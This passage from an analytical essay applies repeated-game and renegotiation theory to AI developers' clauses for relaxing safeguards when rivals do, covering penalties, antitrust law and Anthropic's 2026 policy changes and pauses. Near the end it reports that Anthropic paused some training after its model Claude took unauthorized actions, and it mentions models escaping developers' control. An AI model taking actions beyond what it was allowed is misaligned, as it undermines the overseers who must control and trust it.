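The one-sided penalty is wasteful. While it runs, A and B earn 2 in total instead of 4, and everyone else is exposed to a developer that has dropped its safeguards. Suppose B can pay A, and at the start of the penalty period, before either sets its safeguards, B offers A a payment f to keep A's safeguards in place. A then earns 2 + f instead of 3, and B earns 2 − f instead of −1, so any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off than the penalty would.

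Deterrence now depends on the size of the payment, f. With δ = 0.9, B gains 1 from a lapse and loses 0.9f, so the payment must be at least about 1.11 to deter it. If A settles for a payment of 1, B's total from lapsing is 3 + 0.9 × (1 + 18) = 20.1, which is more than the 20 it would earn by complying. If A settles for 2, the total is 19.2, so B does better to comply. Bargaining after a lapse is therefore dangerous for A, because the lowest payment it would accept is too small to deter the next one. Fixing the amount beforehand is safer. A would lose whatever B saved from a reduction, so the two have no common interest in changing it.

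How such bargaining would turn out is an open theoretical question. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) models the renegotiation itself and finds that, for a class of two-player games, it leads to essentially one outcome, in which each player's payoff is proportional to what it would gain by deviating from cooperation. If developers bargained this way, the company with the most to gain from relaxing its safeguards would get the best terms.

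Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, worked out what payments can achieve under the strong test. In each period, their two players each receive a stock of something transferable, such as money, that both value equally. If the stocks are large enough and the players patient enough, an SRP equilibrium always exists, even in games like Bertrand's that have none without payments. As the players become more patient, the joint payoff in every such equilibrium approaches the maximum.

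For this result, Baliga and Evans assume that each player's stock of money is more than three times the largest payoff in the game. In the base model, that means having more than 9 to hand over in every period, which is a lot when restraint earns a developer only 2. Smaller stocks may be enough in a particular case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Fines alone are not enough either. Suppose A and B kept full safeguards after every lapse and relied only on fines. Either developer could earn at least 3 in any period by relaxing and refusing to pay. To deter both, the plan would have to give each at least 3 per period even while it was being punished, but restraint yields only 4 between them. Baliga and Evans therefore combine the fine with a period of hostile play. Afterwards the players cooperate again, but the offender keeps paying. When the players are very patient, it hands over nearly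 all its gains from cooperation in every period, unless the other player cheats in turn. A single payment would fail the strong test because it would have to grow without limit as the players became more patient. Later work relies less on great patience. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) characterises the payoffs that survive renegotiation at every discount factor, for two players who can transfer money after each round of actions.

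Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic provides for compensation in its clause, so we can only guess what form it would take. Money is the obvious candidate, and some price-fixing cartels have used it. But two competitors who paid each other over the timing of their products might attract antitrust scrutiny. Computing power is nearly as good, since it is scarce and both companies need it. For example, B could supply the extra computing power that A uses to monitor its models.

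Sharing safety tools is less suitable as a penalty. If B gives A a better misuse filter, B keeps its own copy and also benefits if A has fewer accidents. Sharing the filter may be an excellent idea, but B loses too little from it to regret having lapsed.

A delayed release looks more promising. B could hold back its next model for some months while A, with its safeguards intact, sells to customers who would otherwise have waited for B's. This would punish B and benefit A without exposing the public to additional danger. The theorem's second condition requires that the injured developer do at least as well as before, whether by relaxing or through extra sales. But the first condition requires that B lose by refusing, and as long as A keeps full safeguards, B can earn 3 by breaking its promise to wait and relaxing again. A would still need the option of dropping its own safeguards, though it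 would seldom have to use that option if B believed it would.

### Whether the lapsed developer would go first

B has to take part in its own punishment. It must first run with full safeguards for a period while A runs with none, and trust A to restore its own afterwards. In the base model B knows that A will do so, but a real company would have to guess.

Let q be the probability that B attaches to A's return. Suppose that if A does not return, B finds out one period later and both then drop their safeguards for good. Restoring first is worthwhile for B if

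−1 + δ × [2q/(1 − δ) − (1 − q)] ≥ 0.

The −1 is B's payoff during the penalty. The terms in brackets are what B can expect afterwards, either restraint for ever or one more period of −1 and then zero. At δ = 0.9, B should restore its safeguards if q is above about 10%. At δ = 0.5, q must be at least 60%, and at δ = 1/3 it must be 100%. A patient developer should therefore restore its safeguards even if it has considerable doubts about its rival. A developer that expects the race to be decided within a few periods, as some people in the industry do, needs much more trust. This makes the end of the race a more serious problem for the one-sided penalty than the discount factor of 1/3 suggests.

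The calculation changes again if A uses its period of relaxation to pull permanently ahead. B would then lose more than the 3 it loses in the model, and A would have less reason to return to equal terms. But if B's lapse has put B ahead, a penalty that lets A catch up would roughly restore their original positions, which both might find easier to accept.

Baliga and Evans also worry that the offender might refuse a lopsided penalty because it seems unfair, even if refusing leaves it worse off. They reply that the asymmetry is not obviously unfair when the offender broke an agreement it entered voluntarily. This reply is less convincing for AI developers, who have no agreement with one another about safeguards and may not agree that anyone has lapsed. Anthropic's policy notes that one actor's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's". B might sincerely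 consider its safeguards adequate. It would then see A's relaxation as the first lapse, and the same rules would entitle it to punish A.

If both developers cheat at once, Baliga and Evans's plan punishes neither, whereas Farrell and Maskin's punishes one of them. Either rule works when both sides know what happened, but not when each is convinced that the other started it. Baliga and Evans also concede that with a little noise in the game, players might prefer a less rewarding arrangement that needs no punishments to one that exposes them to severe ones. This probably applies to developers, because they have only partial information about each other's safeguards.

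There is some evidence that a leading company can tolerate a temporary disadvantage. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. But Anthropic chose to pause and was not making amends for a lapse, and a company that accepts a delay on its own judgement may still reject one that a competitor demands.

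### Whether the injured developer would gain

The pause is also relevant to A's side of the bargain, where it counts against the view. The penalty is credible because A earns 3 instead of 2 while it runs, and the extra 1 is what A gains by relaxing its safeguards. If A thought that relaxing them would do it more harm than good, its payoff during the penalty would be below 2. B would be losing too, so both would agree to cancel the penalty, as they would if it were mutual relaxation.

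In the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on its developers' readiness to delay it at signs of trouble, by choice or because they must. A company that acts on this belief is unlikely to see a period without safeguards as a reward. Its rivals would know this and doubt that it would carry out the threat. In the base model the two developers are equally tempted, so this problem doesn't arise. Between real companies, the more a developer values its safeguards for their own sake, the less credible its threat to drop them. A careful company that wanted to deter a reckless one might do better to demand compensation, but it would have little recourse if the other refused to pay.

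The threat is most credible for safeguards that both companies find burdensome and would drop if the other kept its own. Extra testing time before a release may be an example, since a company that shortens it gains customers immediately while much of the risk falls on others. Security for model weights is probably not an example, because a company that weakens it exposes its most valuable property to theft.

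### The order of moves in the clauses

A one-sided penalty requires A to have relaxed safeguards while B has full ones, which OpenAI's clause forbids. Its fourth condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, so OpenAI cannot relax at all once that rival has restored full safeguards. OpenAI's marginal-risk argument also fails at that point, because its own safeguards regain their full value once the rival's are back in place. The argument supports relaxation only while the rival is still relaxed, when both developers would want to cancel it, and no longer applies when the penalty would become credible.

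Anthropic's promise to match its competitors once it has strong evidence of their safeguards comes closer to the required order, but only because gathering evidence takes time. Suppose Anthropic learns of a rival's safeguards one period late and goes ahead with its own models whenever the promise does not bind it. A rival that lapses in the first period earns 3. In the second period Anthropic learns of the lapse and relaxes its own safeguards, so the rival earns −1 if it restores its safeguards in that period. In the third period Anthropic learns that the rival has restored its safeguards and restores its own, and both earn 2. These are the same payoffs as under the one-sided penalty.

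But Anthropic has not promised any such delay, and it would have to give up its freedom as soon as the evidence was good enough. A rival that could immediately prove it had restored its safeguards would therefore face no penalty. Faster verification would expose lapses sooner, but it would also shorten the only part of this sequence that penalizes them.

The rival's only assurance that Anthropic will restore its safeguards at the end is Anthropic's published policy. Under that policy, the board can approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A rival that restored its safeguards first could therefore find, partway through its penalty, that the promise it was relying on had changed.

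## The view that harsh threats survive because renegotiation is difficult or deterred

A refuses to cancel the one-sided penalty because A profits from it. Nobody profits from mutual relaxation, so the threat of it would have to survive renegotiation for some other reason. A and B might be unable to reach a deal before the relaxation starts, or each might be afraid to propose one. Some economists defend each explanation, and if either is right, a competitor-conditional clause could deter lapses by threatening an outcome that hurts everyone.

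### When a meeting costs more than it saves

The practical argument comes from research on price-fixing. Members of a cartel have to meet to agree on a price, and meet again to call off a price war after one of them cheats. In *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?* (1997), the economist Barbara McCutcheon argued that antitrust law can help a cartel by making such meetings costly. A firm may risk a fine once for years of high prices, but not risk another just to shorten a price war. The price war then runs its course, and the prospect of it discourages cheating.

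This could work for A and B in the base model. Suppose δ = 0.9 and each meeting lowers each developer's payoff by c. Restraint is worth 20 to each and the alternative is worth 0, so a first meeting is worthwhile if c is below 20. They plan to respond to a lapse by both dropping all safeguards for one period. A second meeting to cancel that period would gain each of them 2, before subtracting c. If c is above 2, they won't hold it, and the relaxation goes ahead, leaving a developer that lapses with 19.2 instead of 20. The threat is therefore credible for any c between 2 and 20. With a milder plan, in which both relax to about 0.56, the lower limit falls to about 1.11, which is the smallest loss that still deters a lapse.

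In *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games*, Andersson and Wengström (2010) read McCutcheon as saying that the cost of renegotiating has to be substantial. They extend the weak test to costly renegotiation and find instead that sufficiently patient firms that compete on price can sustain any collusive profit, no matter how small the cost is.

The base model partly supports both positions. The cost of renegotiating must be at least as large as the gain from a lapse, which is half of what a developer earns in a period of restraint. But that is only about 6% of the total value of restraint when δ is 0.9, and about 0.5% when δ is 0.99. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Andersson and Wengström's *Do Antitrust Laws Facilitate Collusion?* (2007) found that costly communication made collusion more stable, whereas Cooper and Kühn's *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*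 (2014) found that the chance to renegotiate helped collusion.

### What rival developers may lawfully agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could condemn a joint pause per se, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

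Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) covers other kinds of contact between developers. Together, the two articles suggest roughly the following:

| What the developers do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| They test each other's models or do joint safety research | Probably the rule of reason. A statute on joint research can also limit damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output |
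| They share information about cyber threats | A 2015 statute exempts sharing for cybersecurity purposes. Whether it covers other AI safety research is uncertain |
| Each contracts separately with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| They formally agree to pause | A serious risk of condemnation per se |

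Companies already use some of the safer forms. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025, and Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased ones. Felstead also reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement for its members.

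It is uncertain how a court would treat a pause made for safety. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. There is also little official guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry on the subject. A company can ask the department to review a specific proposal, but that takes effort and invites scrutiny.

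McCutcheon's argument depends only on the expected cost of meeting, so an uncertain law can deter renegotiation as well as a clear one. That cost could be high for an AI developer, which could face years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

Antitrust law would obstruct some deals more than others, however. Delaying a release limits output, so an agreement between A and B to resume their delays would be legally risky. Misuse filters and security for model weights limit output much less, if at all, and an agreement to restore them would look more like a common safety standard. Antitrust law therefore does more to protect a threat to stop delaying releases than a threat to weaken filters.

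### Obstacles that work in both directions

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, including verification and consequences for defection, would also help prove that the companies had an agreement. A threat that A and B wrote together would be such a consequence, so the law that discourages them from cancelling the threat also discourages them from making it.

Developers could avoid the problem by acting separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when each published its own clause. But then they can also forgive separately. With almost no effort, B can announce that it has restored its safeguards, and A can announce that it will keep its own, without the two meeting or promising each other anything. McCutcheon's argument applies only if A and B can set up the threat easily but would find it hard to cancel. This may be true if restoring restraint involves details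 that public statements can't settle, such as which tests B must repeat and who checks the results.

A first meeting may not take place even when it is worth its cost. *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Anderlini and Felli, 1999) studies two parties who must bear transaction costs to negotiate. For some levels of cost, they never reach an agreement that would have been worth having. Where agreement is possible, there is still always an equilibrium without one. In the base model, then, a cost below 20 makes restraint worth negotiating but doesn't guarantee that A and B will negotiate it.

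The developers also need to talk to clear up mistakes, and the harsher the threat, the more they lose if they can't cancel it. Suppose that in every period of restraint there is a 5% chance that A and B wrongly conclude that one of them has lapsed. If they can talk easily, they correct the error and restraint is still worth 20 to each. If they can't, its value falls to about 19.1 when their plan calls for one period of mutual relaxation, and to about 13.8 under grim trigger, where a single mistake ends restraint for good.

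### Slow procedures and outside auditors

A company's internal rules can also delay a deal. Mutual relaxation would be a better deterrent if A could relax its safeguards quickly but restore them only slowly. Existing policies tend to do the opposite, because OpenAI's four conditions and Anthropic's approval requirements apply to lowering safeguards or going ahead, not to restoring restraint. These rules give A and B time to settle before the relaxation starts and do little to stop them from ending it.

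A rule with a built-in delay could reverse this. Suppose relaxation followed automatically one period after a lapse, and a decision to cancel it took a further period to take effect. A and B would then both relax their safeguards for one period, whatever they agreed, and that is enough to deter a lapse. But a board that adopts such a rule can also repeal it, so the rule would bind the developers only if someone else controlled the delay. It would also expose the public to a period of weaker safeguards that both companies wanted to end.

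*Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation* (Ramey and Watson, 1999) provides a theoretical reason to look for outside help. In their account, social conventions can limit how often players renegotiate, because the players can't freely reinterpret the labels that a convention attaches to past events. If only A and B know about a lapse, they can agree to call it a misunderstanding, but that would be harder if an independent body had published a finding against B.

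The late-2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence could create bodies of this kind. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

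Outside auditors would probably slow the relaxation of safeguards, since a company would have to explain itself to them. They might speed up restoration, because a rival could rely on an auditor's word that the safeguards were back. They would also make lapses easier to detect, which strengthens any threat, but they would not make A and B less willing to forgive a lapse. If the accord gives the companies a regular forum for talks, it will make it easier to cancel a punishment. The accord does not clearly remove the legal risk, however, because it is voluntary, and Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that obliges developers to stop.

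### Judging a plan by its worst moment

The theoretical defence of harsh threats starts from a different account than Farrell and Maskin's of what the players would agree to, and it doesn't depend on meetings being costly. Several such accounts allow punishments that fail their tests.

Pearce's test compares a punishment with the worst continuation of a rival plan. In the base model with δ = 0.9, a plan that treats A and B alike can sustain full restraint only if it leaves a developer that lapses with a future worth no more than about 18.89, which is 20 minus the 1.11 needed for deterrence. One period of mutual relaxation to 0.56 is just severe enough. Plans that aim for less than full restraint have a worst continuation worth even less, so Pearce's test allows this punishment, even though both developers would earn 20 by skipping it. The test rejects a full period without safeguards, worth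 18, and grim trigger, worth 0, because both are harsher than necessary.

*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (1993), by Dilip Abreu, Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, develops this comparison for games in which the players are in similar positions. The comparison suits two leading developers of about equal strength better than a leader and a company far behind.

Pearce's test depends on what A and B believe about the future. After B lapses, A may accept that restraint must be backed by some punishment and still want to make an exception this time. Pearce rules this out by assuming that players hold stable beliefs about which plans they can renegotiate to. But real companies can nearly always find something special about a particular case. For example, a manager who has since left might have caused B's lapse, and A could then forgive it without expecting to forgive the next one. The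 more plausible such excuses are, the less reason Pearce's test gives to expect the threat to survive renegotiation.

### The right to insist on the original plan

The economists Peter DeMarzo, in work from 1988, and Geir Asheim, in *Extending renegotiation-proofness to infinite horizon games* (1991), instead allowed any player to insist on the original norm. This makes some deals difficult. Suppose A is entitled to a penalty that benefits it, and B offers to compensate A later for waiving it now. When the compensation falls due, B could insist on the original norm, which doesn't require any. A would foresee this and refuse the offer.

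But a right to insist protects a punishment only if someone wants to use that right. In the base model, if the developers restore restraint instead of permanently relaxing safeguards, both of their payoffs rise from 0 to 2 in every period. Neither owes the other anything later, and neither would gain by going back to relaxation. The right therefore helps the one-sided penalty, which was already credible, and does little for mutual relaxation.

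### Punishing whoever proposes forgiveness

Safronov and Strulovici (*Contestable Norms*, 2018) model the negotiation itself. At the end of each period, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan, which takes effect if the other player accepts. If the other player refuses, how play continues can depend on who made the proposal, so a norm can reward the player who refused and punish the one who proposed.

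The norm could deter A and B from renegotiating by punishing whichever of them proposes restraint and is refused. After a lapse, the plan calls for a long spell of mutual relaxation, during which each averages 0.5 per period. Full restraint would give each of them 2. But if B proposes it and A refuses, the norm requires B to keep full safeguards in every period from then on, while A drops its own in three periods out of every five. A would then average 2.6 and B 0.2, so A does better to refuse than to accept, and B does better not to propose. With the roles reversed, A has the same reason not to propose restraint, even though both would do better under it than under mutual relaxation.

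Safronov and Strulovici prove that such norms can sustain a lot of waste when the players' interests conflict. Roughly, an outcome can survive if each player gets more from it than from the other's favourite among the outcomes that neither player could improve on alone. In the base model, A's favourite gives A about 2.67 and B nothing. If the developers are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs above 0 can therefore survive, however often they have the chance to renegotiate. The mechanism fails in games where the players agree on the best outcome, because a player who refuses a good proposal can't get anything better. In this theory, money increases the waste because it makes it easy to fine the proposer and reward the refuser.

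This is the strongest theoretical support for harsh threats, but it requires A and B to punish each other for proposing to restore safeguards. No developer's policy contains such a provision, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI or Anthropic announcing one. A and B must also be able to identify the proposer, but the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development had signatories from several rival companies, and a government or an auditor could propose a return to restraint without being a player.

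The theory also implies that a norm of punishing peace offers, which can protect a threat, can equally keep developers permanently at low safeguards because nobody dares to propose anything better. Defenders of these clauses would not want that outcome. Strulovici and Safronov have since worked with the opposite assumption, that players agree on efficient cooperation whenever they get the chance.

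### What happens if the talks fail

David Miller and Joel Watson also model the talks, but they rule out punishing the proposer. Their 2013 paper, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, assumes that what players do after failed talks does not depend on how the talks broke down. Their 2023 paper, *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, explains this assumption. If the players disagree, they fall back on the behaviour they arranged in their most recent agreement. This behaviour can depend on who lapsed, but not on who made the latest proposal or what it contained. If the players agree on a credible plan, they carry it out.

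In this theory, players who can transfer money always settle, so the harsh fallback never occurs. The fallback still determines the terms of the settlement. Suppose the fallback after B's lapse is the one-sided penalty, which gives A 3 and B −1 for a period. A and B can earn 4 between them by keeping their safeguards, 2 more than under the penalty. If they have equal bargaining power, they split the extra 2 equally. Both keep full safeguards and B pays A 2, which leaves A with 4 and B with 0. Discounted at δ = 0.9, the payment is a loss of 1.8 to B when it decides whether to lapse, which is more than the 1 it would gain by lapsing.

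If talks failed, mutual relaxation would give each developer 0, so they would agree to split the 4 from restraint into 2 each, with no payment. B would get the same as it would have without the lapse. A threat that hurts both sides equally therefore doesn't deter, even if both are certain that it will be carried out when talks fail.

The same pattern appears in Miller and Watson's draft *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*. In its prisoner's dilemma, patient players with equal bargaining power can sustain full cooperation only if a lone defector gains more than the other player loses, both measured against mutual defection. Otherwise, they can't sustain any cooperation. The base model meets this condition, since the defector gains 3 and the other player loses 1.

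Bargaining power also affects how well the threat works. If A gets a share s of the 2 that a settlement saves, B pays 1 + 2s. At δ = 0.9, A needs a share of only about 6% to deter B. At δ = 0.5, A needs half, and B also needs half to deter A. So two developers this impatient can restrain each other with a one-period penalty only if they have equal bargaining power. If one needs a settlement much more urgently than the other, perhaps because it is short of money or computing power, it can't extract enough to deter its rival.

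In Miller and Watson's theory, bargaining after a lapse is much less dangerous than it first appeared, as long as the outcome if talks fail favours the injured developer and the two developers can pay each other. Neither company's clause specifies that outcome.

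## The view that relaxing needs no threat and restoring is the hard part

If B has dropped its safeguards, A gets −1 by keeping its own and 0 by dropping them. A therefore relaxes out of self-interest, whether or not it hopes to deter anyone. On this view, a competitor-conditional clause describes what a developer under competitive pressure would do anyway, and the renegotiation objection rests on misreading the clause as a threat that A might lack the will to carry out. Rivals should instead doubt A's promise to restore its safeguards later.

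A and B may well agree to restore restraint, as the objection predicts. But each gains 1 by breaking the agreement in the period when it takes effect. Suppose both have dropped all safeguards and agree to restore them next period, and that if either fails to do so, both stay relaxed for good. A thinks B will keep its word with probability p. Restoring costs A a one-off amount k, perhaps because it has to withdraw a product or repeat tests. At δ = 0.9, restoring is worthwhile for A if

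20p − (1 − p) − k ≥ 3p, or p ≥ (1 + k)/18.

If restoring costs nothing, A needs to see only about a 6% chance that B will comply. If restoring costs 5, A needs to see a one-in-three chance. At δ = 0.5, restraint is worth only 4 in total, and the chance must be at least 50% even if restoring costs nothing.

But relaxing safeguards is just as tempting before anyone lapses, and A resists it then because it fears B's response. If fear of the other's response could keep both developers restrained at the start, it should be able to do so again. Restoring safeguards is harder than keeping them in the first place only if relaxing them has changed something, for instance by destroying trust, raising k or putting one developer ahead.

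### When a rival has already created the danger

Developers usually justify such relaxations by citing risk, not profit. A's safeguards prevent a harm only if it would not have happened through someone else's model. If B releases a model that helps people make a dangerous pathogen, anyone A's filters block can use B's model instead. A's filters then prevent less harm at the same cost. The provisions in both companies' policies rest on this marginal-risk argument.

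The strength of this argument depends on how likely a single unguarded model is to cause a disaster. Suppose each unguarded model gives attackers an 80% chance of success, independently of the others. If B keeps its safeguards, A's safeguards reduce the risk from 80% to zero. If B has dropped them, A's reduce it only from 96% to 80%, or 16 percentage points. If the chance is 10% per model, A's safeguards reduce the risk by 10 points when B keeps its own and by 9 when B has dropped them. The argument is therefore strongest when one unguarded model is already likely to cause a disaster. It is stronger at every level of risk if the same attackers would succeed with either model, because a second unguarded model then adds no risk.

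The argument also applies better to misuse than to accidents, because A's models are no less likely to escape if B loses control of one of its own.

This reasoning does not involve deterrence, and it would justify A's relaxation even if B never learned of it. The same reasoning also limits how much the relaxation can hurt B. An adjustment that met OpenAI's condition of not meaningfully increasing the overall risk could hurt a rival through competition, but it would hardly add to the danger both developers face.

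Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as the argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is doubtful in a repeated game, because B's conduct depends partly on how B expects A to respond. A therefore can't simply take the risk from B's models as given, and a developer that does so after every lapse has given up on influencing its rivals.

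### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026 is the main case for this view. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons.

The first was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The second reason was a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety rules. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which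 calls its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Rivalry explains only part of the change, because unclear tests and unattainable security would trouble a company even if it had no competitors. But Anthropic's executives stressed rivalry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The news site Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

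The earlier policy had partly worked as Anthropic hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic found that it could manage the safeguards it had promised for its models at that stage. Setting an example seems to have worked while following it demanded little.

Two researchers writing for GovAI trace how Anthropic's exception for rivals' conduct grew. In the 2023 policy it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Under both versions, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. Since February it has started from a lower level, and it adopts the stricter safeguards only if others do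 or if it has a clear lead.

This reversal matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. The old policy required evidence of a lapse before Anthropic could relax, so a lack of information favoured restraint. Anthropic now has to match its rivals' good conduct only when it has evidence of that conduct, so without information it is free not to.

The GovAI researchers disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. In the terms of the base model, its relaxation x stayed the same, but its promise about later periods changed. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company would not keep. They also think the old exception gave a company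 that wanted to use it a perverse incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

Their main worry about other companies is that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by then. If the worry is justified, a developer can lead others to relax their safeguards just by announcing that it might relax its own.

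### The critics and the value of a promise

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old commitment. He still counts it as a broken promise that people had relied on, and he expects it to make trust harder between the companies and between them and governments. He also argues that the new policy goes beyond the marginal-risk argument. The old exception applied when a rival had reached a threshold first, or was about to, so that "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". The new policy lets Anthropic reach a threshold before anyone else has created the danger.

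Others whom Mowshowitz quotes disagree about how firm the old commitment was. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for having made the promise. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, considers the new policy a substantial improvement, but concedes that he and some colleagues showed poor judgement in making the old commitments sound firmer than they were. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, fears that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

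These complaints bear on whether a developer would restore its safeguards. Kaplan said that Anthropic was committed to doing as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz replied that a company that has just withdrawn one commitment should say that it "intends" to do this. A rival deciding whether to restore its safeguards has the same problem, because it has to rely on Anthropic's promise to match them after seeing the company take back a more demanding promise.

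Mowshowitz adds that a company's commitments were enforceable only because people would be angry if it broke them. If so, replacing commitments with intentions removes that penalty. A later result is mild evidence against his pessimism. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a non-binding goal almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons and comparing the results with those of outside testers. But this goal did not require Anthropic to delay a model, which is what competitive pressure would discourage.

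Critics of OpenAI had raised a similar worry ten months before Anthropic's change. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over the new framework, though some praised its clearer risk categories. The clause about rivals drew sharper comment. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the company, took it to mean that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions and that nothing it promised about safety was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

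Neither critic treats the clause as an attempt to deter anyone. If Marcus is right about OpenAI's motives, the company would relax its safeguards under pressure with or without the clause, and the clause only reveals this to its rivals. Knowing this might deter a rival that had expected OpenAI to keep its safeguards. It might also encourage a rival that feared being the first to relax, by suggesting that OpenAI would soon follow.

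### Whether anyone has gone back

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly restored a safeguard it had relaxed because of a rival, though another developer may have. Anthropic did not bring back the pause commitment in any of the policy updates it listed through the end of April 2026. This is only weak evidence that restoring is hard, because neither company has openly used its clause, so there has been little to restore.

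The nearest cases are pauses that followed a company's own problems. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that after three security incidents Anthropic stopped the riskier parts of one stage of training for several weeks. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return only once their teams met security criteria. By September the company had resumed most of the training under new safeguards.

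Anthropic took a larger step on 30 November, when it postponed the main training of its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company had also paused general releases because its misuse filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

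In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. Six weeks may not be long enough to count. But Anthropic did tighten its safeguards under competitive pressure, without a matching promise from any rival, which is hard to explain on this view. On the other hand, the company was raising its standards for new models, not returning to an agreement that a competitor had broken. Johnson also reads Amodei's essay as a sign that Anthropic won't stand by while others overtake it, and as an attempt to encourage them towards a wider halt.

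Agreeing to slow down is quicker than doing it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven weeks later.

### Relaxations that nobody can undo

A developer can lengthen its tests again or tighten a filter, but it cannot recall model weights it has published, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep them, copy them and train away the model's refusals. The same is true of weights stolen while the developer's security is weak.

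A lead gained by relaxing safeguards can also last after the safeguards are restored. Anthropic has promised to delay while it is clearly ahead. If a rival caught up by relaxing its safeguards, that promise would no longer apply, even if the rival later restored them.

Irreversibility changes what A and B can renegotiate. Suppose B relaxes to 0.5 and can never go back. If A keeps full safeguards, A earns 0.5 per period and B earns 2.5. If A also relaxes to 0.5, each earns 1. B would like A to keep its safeguards, but A has no reason to agree because it gains 0.5 per period by matching B. No remaining option is better for both than relaxing to 0.5 together. In the base model both would have preferred full restraint, but here B's lapse has made that impossible.

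Farrell and Maskin's test does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes the game ahead is always the same. If one compares only the outcomes that remain possible, A's matching relaxation is credible and deters B. B gains 0.5 in the period of its lapse and then loses 1 in every later period, a loss worth 9 at δ = 0.9. B does not gain from lapsing if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Payments would weaken the threat, as they did in the one-sided penalty. If A accepted the minimum payment of 0.5 per period to keep its safeguards, B would still come out 0.5 ahead.

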